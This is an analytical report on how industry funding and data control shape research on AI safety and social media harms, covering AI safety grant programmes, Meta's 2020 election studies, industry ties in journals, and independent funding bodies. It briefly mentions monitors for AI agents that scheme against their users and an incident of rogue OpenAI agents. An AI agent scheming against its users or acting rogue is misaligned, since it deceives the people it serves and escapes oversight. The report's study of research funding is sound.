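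The second round took open applications on more specific topics: biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund received over 100 proposals and gave more than $5 million to 11 of them. For example, SecureBio will test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research will build monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users.

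The two rounds are more alike than their topics suggest. Judging by their titles, seven of the second round's 11 projects mainly test or measure something, which is what the association wanted in 2023. The other four deal with monitoring, detection or how groups of AI agents behave.

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The fund had already set the second round's topics in calls published in late 2024, but the takeover could have affected the choice of winners, who were not announced until December 2025. The Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process", without naming the reviewers or saying when they decided.

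The only clear change since the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund is the plan for the remaining money. In 2024 the fund said it was eager for suggestions about its research agenda, and that future calls would cover identifying risks, assessing ways to deal with them and putting those measures into practice. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* now promises "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The Forum may prefer narrower questions, but the fund has also spent at least half of its original $10 million or so, and the small amount left is easier to spend on small projects. The next awards will be better evidence of the Forum's preferences, particularly if it explains who decided what counts as a bottleneck.

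The change of manager matters even if it has not yet affected any grants. Until 2025, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an outside organisation to reject it, but now the company's own association runs the fund.

### Grants that OpenAI chose itself

In 2023, OpenAI and Schmidt announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, which offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt's side. OpenAI still wrote the topics and chose the winners itself, without an intermediary.

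OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* invited university laboratories, non-profits and individuals to apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students to apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI was particularly interested in whether weak supervisors can train stronger systems, what happens inside a model, and how AI can help people check the work of other AI. It also mentioned several other subjects and said its list was incomplete.

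OpenAI's conditions were light. It asked researchers for a short email every three months and expected them to make their results public. It also invited them to a shared online workspace and planned office hours with its staff. These terms would give the company little control over results. But OpenAI especially wanted people who had never worked on alignment, and it offered them its own list of problems and regular contact with its researchers. In Holman and Bruner's model, a company's preferred method spreads because newcomers copy well-funded colleagues.

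OpenAI later took the same approach to a harm closer to its business, AI's effect on mental health. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (December 2025) offered up to $2 million for outside studies. The company's own experts had reviewed more than 1,000 entries by the end of January 2026. According to OpenAI, the grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so the budget would cover only 20 of the largest ones.

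In November 2026 the company pledged another $2 million to an international network that studies how AI affects children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. The commitment to publish goes further than a promise not to interfere, because a sponsor can also benefit when unwelcome results go unpublished.

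Much larger sums may come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI. The first four subjects are biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba wants the model safety programme to support independent institutions that evaluate models. If one of them takes the foundation's money and then tests an OpenAI model, it will be judging a product of the company its funder controls.

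Other companies support people or supply tools. Anthropic runs a fellows programme that gives independent researchers money, mentors and computing power, and OpenAI has started a fellowship too, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Anthropic's fellows usually publish their work. A mentor can influence a fellow's choice of question much more than a reviewer who reads one proposal can, and may also teach the fellow more.

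Thinking Machines, another AI developer, awards its grants as credits for Tinker, its tool for training models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The suggested topics include training models to be better at defending computer systems without making them much better at carrying out attacks. The company deliberately left the list of topics open, but the credits would not help a researcher who wants to interview people harmed by AI.

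### Why involve the companies at all

In 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, an American computer science group, wrote that universities lacked the data, specialised computers and trained engineers that large technology companies had built up. OpenAI similarly says that outsiders often can't study the most advanced models in depth. The company's staff also see how these models fail in daily use, so they could warn a panel that a proposed test is too easy for current models, or that a supposed safety problem disappeared two versions ago.

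The NSF also argued in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that companies can apply results faster if researchers frame their questions around real data and systems. A method for finding bias, for example, is of little use if it works only on a small set of invented data.

But a company can provide all of this without choosing who gets funded. Amazon offered advice and software to researchers whom the NSF had already selected, and let them decline both. Benkler suggested going further and making companies share data through protected databases that publicly funded researchers could use. Researchers would then not need a sponsor's goodwill to get access, but a government would have to be willing to force companies to share.

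Speed is a better argument for letting a company decide alone. OpenAI promised applicants for its Superalignment grants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, while the NSF aimed for six months. Models change several times a year, so an experiment designed for one model may be out of date before a slower funder pays for it. Other programmes suggest that this speed comes from having a single decision-maker rather than from company money itself. The AI Safety Fund took about a year to announce the winners from its second set of calls, while the Alignment Project, run by a government, planned to go from first applications to decisions in about ten weeks.

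OpenAI also argues that outside teams should test different assumptions and explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", because today's main methods may stop working as AI improves. This is a good reason for a company to fund a programme like the Alignment Project instead of picking projects itself.

### Harms outside the topics

Companies that help choose the topics may leave out harms that come from their own business. The AI Safety Fund's second round was largely about what criminals or terrorists might do with AI and how AI agents might behave. None of its topics covered how companies collect personal data, whether competition leads them to release models too early, or what happens to workers whose jobs AI takes over. The Alignment Project has a similar gap, since a system can do exactly what its owner intends and still harm other people. The project's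 organisers would consider work on privacy only if it was linked to AI safety and security risks.

It is hard to blame companies for the gap in the Alignment Project, because the project's topics were set by a government institute with a mandate to study serious security risks. Independent experts might also put biological weapons ahead of privacy. A subject's absence from one programme is therefore weak evidence of the sponsor's motives. Counts of what AI safety researchers publish are better evidence of whether the field neglects that subject.

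There are also clear counterexamples. Amazon paid for research on bias after outsiders found bias in its product, and OpenAI's grants on mental health and children concern possible harms to its own users. The OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme on jobs. A company may fund such work because it wants a better product, expects regulation or needs to repair its reputation, and the research can be useful whatever the reason.

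The objection is stronger for the questions within a topic. OpenAI's material for applicants on mental health listed datasets covering different cultures and languages, and prototypes of suitable conversations. Both could make a chatbot safer. But a researcher might instead ask whether a company designs its chatbot to keep lonely people talking because that brings in more money. OpenAI's experts could fund that study, but they would be inviting an outsider to investigate their employer's business decisions. If they declined, there would be no independent board, as there is in some other fields, to overrule them.

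OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on mental health and pledged $2 million for research on children, compared with $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. A grant of $100,000 or less can pay for interviews or a short experiment, but following thousands of chatbot users for several years would cost far more.

Philanthropists can fund research on questions that companies avoid. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving rogue OpenAI agents. But this money is still partly tied to the industry. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding, put at $40 billion a year, depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies.

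## What gets studied when companies control data and models

A grant from an independent charity is of little use to a researcher who can't get the company data a study needs. To find out whether a social media feed makes people angrier, for example, a researcher has to know what the feed showed them, and usually only the platform has that record. Companies that hold the data or the model therefore also select what gets studied, because they can block a study that someone else has agreed to fund, even if they have no part in the funding decision.

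Outsiders can study most other products without the manufacturer's help. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) contrasts platforms with food and drugs, which scientists can test for themselves. Tobacco companies could pay for research on carpet fumes, but they could not stop an epidemiologist from comparing smokers with non-smokers. A platform's ranking system, by contrast, runs on the company's computers, and the company can change it at any time.

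Access has also become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X (then Twitter) stopped giving academics free automated access to its data in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year later. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to a court's approval, to protect American teenagers with measures such as default time limits. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to check whether the measures work.

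### How Meta and the academics shared control

In 2020 Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group and chose 15 other researchers, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023).

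In one of the experiments, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) sampled 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed all political advertising from the feeds of a random subset for six weeks before the vote and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Outsiders could hardly have run this experiment without Meta.

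Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, was the project's rapporteur, or official observer. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings and had access to emails, drafts and journal reviews. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The table combines Wagner's account with that of Allcott and colleagues.

| Part of the project | Who controlled it |
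|---|---|
| Costs | Meta paid for data collection; the academics took no money from Meta |
| Design and analysis | Lead academics had the final say, but Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds |
| Raw data | Meta kept and processed it; the academics checked the code |
| Text and publication | Lead academics; Meta could not block results |
| Order of the papers | Both sides agreed it, with guidance from Meta |

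Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the academics had only "independence by permission". They made their own decisions within limits that Meta set. Early on, some wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation and test them on real users. Meta refused, so the experiments tested changes such as deactivating an account or showing posts in chronological order.

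The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team was working with. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, which would leave outsiders unlikely to learn about data they did not know to ask for.

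Meta's researchers also recommended which of the 17 planned papers to finish first. They favoured the experiments, which they told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. There were ordinary reasons to start with experiments, which are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. But when the first four papers came out in July 2023, with at least 13 still to come, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

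Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, added that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and said nobody serious had blamed social media alone. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. One safeguard did work. Meta wanted to publish the statement before the papers, but waited after Stroud and Tucker protested.

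The choice of academics may also have limited the project. They all had connections to Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Meta's data, and Wagner acknowledged that one could call them "pre-vetted by Meta". Some were longtime critics of the company, though. At least two list research funding from a related company in disclosures published by the NBER, an American economics research organisation.

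### A feed that changed during the experiment

The main dispute about the project is about something Meta did outside the academics' control. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook's usual, algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, so a reader might conclude that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

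During those three months, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) looked for the effect of these changes in separate data on the news links that Facebook users saw. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower. So for just over half of the experiment, people with the usual feed probably saw a smaller share of news from untrustworthy sources than normal.

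As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the usual feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes removed 24% of such content from the usual feed throughout the experiment, that feed would have contained about 78 units without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. The changes covered only part of the experiment, which would make their effect smaller, but a surge in election rumours may have hidden some of that effect. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently. They conclude only that the changes may explain a considerable part of the gap.

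It is less clear whether the changes affected the finding that neither feed did much to change people's political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues think the changes may also have affected other results that depend on how much misinformation people saw. Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study. But a company that knew it was being studied could do that, and the public still does not know the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes.

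*Science* published the criticism with an editorial warning that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already written that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and they later acknowledged that the measures could have affected their findings, according to Heiss and Freiling.

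Members of the team have been less willing to accept broader criticism. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) deny that they gave Meta control over how to code variables, or that their research was part of an effort to absolve platforms of responsibility, but they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered, in *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate. They added that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

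The lead academics controlled the analysis and reviewed the code that prepared the data. But control over the analysis doesn't help much if the company changes the product during the experiment and the paper doesn't tell readers. The critics also relied on Meta, since Bagchi and colleagues found the problem in a dataset the company had supplied. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on a later election.

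*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* objects to the statistics in the election studies. In the experiment where people left the platform, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, so the result no longer counted as significant. Meta's own researchers had used a looser threshold of 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. The difference is weak evidence that Meta biased the election studies, because the correction is good practice and the academics had the final say on design, but it does mean that a possible harm faced a stricter test than a benefit.

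Researchers can avoid some of these problems by working without the platform. Piccardi and colleagues did this when they changed the ranking of posts that expressed hostility between parties, which altered participants' feelings about their political opponents. Tucker, who had co-led the academics on the Meta project, and Jenny Allen later discussed the experiment in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, explaining that such experiments usually require the platform's collaboration. Meta had refused to let academics invent this kind of new intervention in 2020.

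### Industry ties in 295 papers

The academics on the Meta project described their relationship with the company in detail, which is unusual in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several of their sister journals. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public research database, for mentions of social media and platform names.

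The researchers looked up whether and when each of the 1,210 authors had received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their employees. They then checked every funding and employment link by hand against another source. They counted a paper as having a tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

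By this measure, 49% of the 295 papers had ties to industry, but authors disclosed ties anywhere in the published article in only 20%. In 227 papers, the authors explicitly declared no competing interests, yet 42% of those papers had ties.

 

Ties to companies were concentrated among a small group of prominent researchers. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but almost all authors with six or more papers in the sample did. The top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration.

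Many editors and reviewers also had industry ties. Among papers with an academic editor, 35% had one with a recent link to industry, which none of the published papers disclosed. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the 49% because they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones.

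The count includes remote ties. A paper about Twitter counts if one author recently wrote something with a Microsoft employee, and collaboration was a more common tie than funding. The count also misses much of the company funding. When the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose some of their own links to companies, including one member's role in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018. They have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot easily check how they classified each author.

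To see whether industry ties varied by subject, the team grouped papers whose reference lists overlapped, which produced five topics. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the papers in each would have had them. Mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis were close to that share. Ties were unusually common in research on users sharing misinformation, much of which tests how people respond to false headlines. They were sparse in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms caused by the platform itself. The sample contained nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, although each received about half as many citations.

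A company that wanted to draw attention to its users' behaviour and away from its product would welcome this pattern. But the study cannot show that money caused it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues say. Like the topic comparisons that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed, it cannot separate researchers who changed subject from those whom companies supported because they already studied users. Companies may also make offers to researchers because they are already prominent. Access could explain some of the pattern too, if people who studied platform dynamics could use public posts and needed less help from companies. In that case, the end of free access to X's data would have hurt the more independent part of the field most.

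### What AI companies publish on safety

Academics who study AI can often pay to use a company's model, but the company keeps the records of users' questions and the model's answers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies and universities publish under these conditions. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six leading American universities.

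The researchers first searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", then used an OpenAI model to confirm that each paper was relevant and assign it to one of eight categories. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper.

Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias faded at the companies but remained much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be adjusted before release, instead of measuring whether a product in use makes more errors about some groups of people than others. This change in framing would be drift even if the number of papers on bias had stayed the same.

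The classification may exaggerate the decline somewhat because each paper could belong to only one category. For example, a paper that tested a model for bias might have counted as testing.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI, including papers that weren't about safety. The table gives the number of these papers, adjusted for authorship, and their share of each group's total.

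| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

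Among the topics on this list, the companies gave accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, about twice as large a share of their papers as universities did, perhaps because customers notice such errors. The companies' overall shortfall comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although lawsuits had already raised the issue. Their keyword search may have missed papers that use other words, and several of the numbers are too small to support firm comparisons.

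The universities' share is also low, so working for a company cannot fully explain why so few papers cover these subjects. Lack of access may be part of the reason, because a university team cannot easily study how a chatbot affects its users without records of their conversations. Companies have those records but may be reluctant to publish evidence that someone could use against them in court. Some may do the research and keep it private. Google DeepMind's public output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, so a company may be studying these subjects even if it publishes little about them.

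Company papers also have disproportionate influence. The five companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the six universities, but their papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers. A student who starts with the best-known papers on AI safety will therefore probably read a lot of company research on alignment and testing.

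### Papers that companies paid for

Strauss and colleagues compared researchers by employer, so a Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university author. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how company grants affect academics. Gnewuch and Ruas studied funding directly in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

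Companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public bodies and non-profits funded 51%. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes leave funders out and may not mention free computing or access to models.

The median company-funded paper was cited 86 times, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable money and 10 for those with no acknowledged funding. Companies may pick stronger researchers or give them better equipment, so the money may not explain the difference. Company-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects. The ten fields they cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none.

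Gnewuch and Ruas did not count papers on safety or rights, so they cannot say whether company grants draw academics away from either topic. Someone could find out by combining their funding records with the topics Strauss and colleagues used. Both datasets are old by AI standards, since one ends in 2022 and the other in March 2025, before OpenAI offered its grants on mental health and children.

### Other reasons for the shift in AI research

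AI changed a great deal over the period Strauss and colleagues studied. Models that hold conversations and carry out tasks need more alignment and testing than models that only complete sentences, so some of the growth in alignment and testing research would have happened whoever funded it. But new capabilities should have affected research at universities too, so they don't explain why bias research remained much more prominent there than at the companies.

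Researchers' own beliefs may explain more of this difference. Strauss and colleagues trace work on alignment and evaluation partly to the idea that an advanced model could become a catastrophic danger. Someone who believes this has good reason to study the model before release, and to want a job at a company that builds one. Companies could then end up with many such people without telling anyone what to study. Alignment also makes products more useful, so commercial motives and sincere concern can lead to the same research. Strauss and colleagues think both played a part, but they did not ask the researchers about their motives, and paper counts cannot separate the two.

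Philanthropists have paid for alignment research at universities and non-profits, and may have drawn some academics towards it. Their funding is a weaker explanation for what companies' own employees publish. The study left out non-profits such as Redwood Research, where philanthropic money probably matters more.

Political pressure can remove subjects from research, as it did when the Pentagon cancelled Minerva's studies of migration and climate change. But Donald Trump returned to office only two months before the sample of AI papers ends, so his administration can have had little effect on them. Earlier pressure, or companies' expectations of pressure, might have affected them. Counting papers through 2026 would test this explanation better.

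People often move between universities and AI companies, and comparing their work before and after the move can help separate some of these causes. If researchers who studied bias stopped soon after joining a company, while similar colleagues who stayed at universities continued, the employer would be a likely reason. If they had already turned to alignment before moving, their own interests would explain more of the change.

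### Europe's right of access to data

Researchers in the European Union no longer depend entirely on companies' willingness to share data. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 requires these companies to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, including threats to elections, children and fundamental rights.

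A national regulator, not the company, decides whether a researcher qualifies. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and say who funds their work. According to Heiss and Freiling, the data can include posts and comments, account information, and details of how a company chooses and tests its algorithms. If this right had existed in 2020, academics could have asked for records of Meta's emergency changes. But it covers only data, so they could not have used it to make Meta run an experiment that removed political advertising from people's feeds.

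Heiss and Freiling cite studies from 2024 which found that many platforms interpreted the rules on eligibility and risk too narrowly, and rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason. Platforms also dispute what they have to hand over. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data", and that companies tend to read it as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. These might suit a researcher counting how often people share false stories, but not one who needs to read the posts to understand how harassment works.

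MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), which surveyed 14 national regulators that summer, stresses that the law's daily operation depends on their resources and coordination. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes a talk that September in which the researcher Katrin Weller called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

In August 2026 the European Commission applied the law to ChatGPT by adding it to the list of very large search engines. It used that category because ChatGPT can search the web and the law has no category for large AI services. Researchers may therefore be able to request some of the evidence about deployed systems that Strauss and colleagues found missing. It is less clear whether they can see conversations that involve no searching, or what happens when other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.

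## Arrangements that separate the money from the choice of research

A researcher who gets a platform's data under European law still needs someone to pay for the study, and the companies under study often have the most money. Several programmes have tried to take an industry's money while keeping the industry out of the choice of projects. The table lists four, the oldest of which began in the United States in 1980, while the newest depends on a British levy on gambling companies that took effect in April 2025.

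| | Health Effects Institute | UK mobile phone programme | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | UK gambling levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers | Government and phone companies | BP | Gambling operators, by law |
| Who appoints the board | Sponsors must agree to the members | Government set up an expert committee | BP and an alliance of Gulf states, half each | Ministers appoint the board of UKRI, the national research funder |
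| Who writes the topics | The institute, after consulting sponsors and others | The committee, starting from an expert report | The board, within agreed themes | UKRI |
| Who scores | Outside experts, then a research committee | Outside referees and the committee | Outside reviewers and the board | UKRI's expert reviewers |
| Who can veto a project | The institute's board | The committee | The board | UKRI |
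| Who controls the results | Researchers, who also owe the institute a full report | Researchers | Researchers, who must share their data | Researchers and their universities |
| Is the money committed in advance? | For about five years at a time | In part | Yes, $500 million over ten years | The law sets the levy; the programme runs to 2030 |

### Two committees at the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Congress required vehicle companies to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and each side produced what Daniel Greenbaum called "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). In 1980 the two sides created the Health Effects Institute to do research they could both trust. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, and Greenbaum was its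 president when he wrote the paper.

The sponsors can influence the institute at two points. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must approve its board members, and they comment on its five-year research plan, as do scientists and environmental groups. The board appoints a research committee and a review committee without consulting the sponsors, according to the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). No current employee of a sponsor may sit on the board or either committee. Greenbaum's *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012) adds that committee members must not have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field, a rule that gives the board some freedom to decide who is too partisan.

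The federal award record for the EPA's latest grant, as reproduced by HigherGov, describes how the institute chooses projects. The institute expects to issue one call for applications a year, each leading to four to eight studies. Outside experts assess the applications, and the research committee selects the winners. The board examines the whole selection process before giving final approval, so the board, rather than the sponsors, can still stop a project at a late stage.

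Once a study ends, the review committee reviews it. Its members had no part in choosing the study, so they have less reason than the research committee to want it to look worthwhile. At least two statisticians take part in each review, and the committee publishes a commentary alongside the results.

Researchers can publish in journals without the institute's approval, but they must give it a report on every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing. Sponsors elsewhere have withheld such results. Bero told the National Academies workshop that one company never published seven of its 19 trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain.

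### Testing the institute on the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the city with the most fine-particle pollution than in the city with the least. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17% between its most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies to set new limits on fine particles.

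Industry and members of Congress questioned the results, and some critics demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute selected and supervised the researchers. The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions early on, but the expert panel oversaw the work. A separate panel of the review committee then assessed the results.

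Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors that made no material difference. For the Six Cities study, it estimated that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city, rather than the 26% originally reported. For the larger study, its estimate was 18% instead of 17%. The team could not audit the air quality data in the larger study, so it built its own dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

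The team then tested whether the association depended on the choice of statistical model. Adding information on exercise, lung function and marriage made little difference. Allowing for the gradual fall in particle pollution during the Six Cities study weakened the association substantially, although it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, neighbouring cities tended to have similar pollution and similar death rates, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Correcting for this also weakened the association. Adding sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that was itself associated with deaths, weakened it too.

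Krewski's team upheld the original finding, which was unwelcome to an industry that paid about half of the institute's budget. But the team also concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths, so the EPA did not get everything it might have wanted either. Together, these conclusions suggest that the institute was not trying to please either sponsor.

This is good evidence that the institute could protect a result from its sponsors. It is weaker evidence that the institute could choose its questions independently of them, because the EPA and industry had both called for the reanalysis. A harder test would be a question that both sponsors wanted to avoid.

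The institute's later work gives some reassurance. At its sponsors' urging, it funded three teams to study exposure to very low levels of fine particles among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. All three found that this exposure was associated with poor health, which could support tighter limits on vehicles. An experiment that exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone found few effects on the heart, a result that industry could welcome. But much of this account comes from the institute and its president. Comparing its studies with those the EPA and companies funded separately on the same pollutants would be more convincing.

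### An uneven balance in 2025

The Health Effects Institute's website still describes its funding from the EPA and vehicle makers as typically balanced (Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*). However, its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to the same programme, the EPA's share of the combined funding fell from 45% to 30%.

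The EPA's air pollution grants to the institute fell, perhaps partly because of timing, but its contracts for separate research on energy, including oil and gas extraction, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so the agency's total funding did not fall. The institute still spent about $2.5 million more than it received that year, after a deficit of $2.2 million the year before, so it had smaller reserves to draw on if a sponsor left.

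In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute $15 million over five years. That averages $3 million a year, more than the institute's air pollution programme received in the year to June 2025 but less than it received the year before. If industry contributions stay the same, the EPA will provide about 36% of the combined total.

A funder may cancel a five-year grant early. In spring 2025 the EPA cancelled many university grants before the research was finished. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes one of the affected projects, a study of how extreme heat and air pollution together affect children's health in New York state.

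Equal funding protects the institute only if its sponsors want different things. The award record lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the EPA's goals for the grant, alongside clean air. This is an administrative label, and nothing suggests that it has affected the choice of studies. But if the EPA came to share the carmakers' view of pollution limits, the institute would no longer have two sponsors with opposing interests, even if each still paid exactly half.

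### Mobile phones and who paid for the experiments

Britain faced a similar problem with mobile phones. In 2000 an expert group chaired by William Stewart, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, recommended more research on whether phones and their masts were harmful. The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme began the following year. The government and phone companies shared the total cost of about £13.6 million.

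A committee of mostly university scientists chose the projects, and the Department of Health managed the money on the committee's behalf. Because the companies paid into a common fund, they could not refuse to pay for a particular study, as the NFL did with Robert Stern's.

The committee funded studies whose findings could have embarrassed the companies. In one, Paul Elliott of Imperial College London and colleagues (2010) compared 1,397 young children who had cancer with 5,588 who did not, and found no association between the cancers and the mothers' exposure to radio waves from phone masts during pregnancy. The programme's final report, in 2014, found no evidence that phones or masts harmed health, although cancers that take decades to develop were harder to rule out.

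A sceptic could reply that a programme partly funded by phone companies was bound to reassure people. Anke Huss, then at the University of Bern, and colleagues (2007) had already examined whether results in this field varied with the source of funding. They reviewed 59 experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to the kind of radio waves phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, reaction times, hormones and symptoms. They counted how many experiments reported at least one statistically significant effect.

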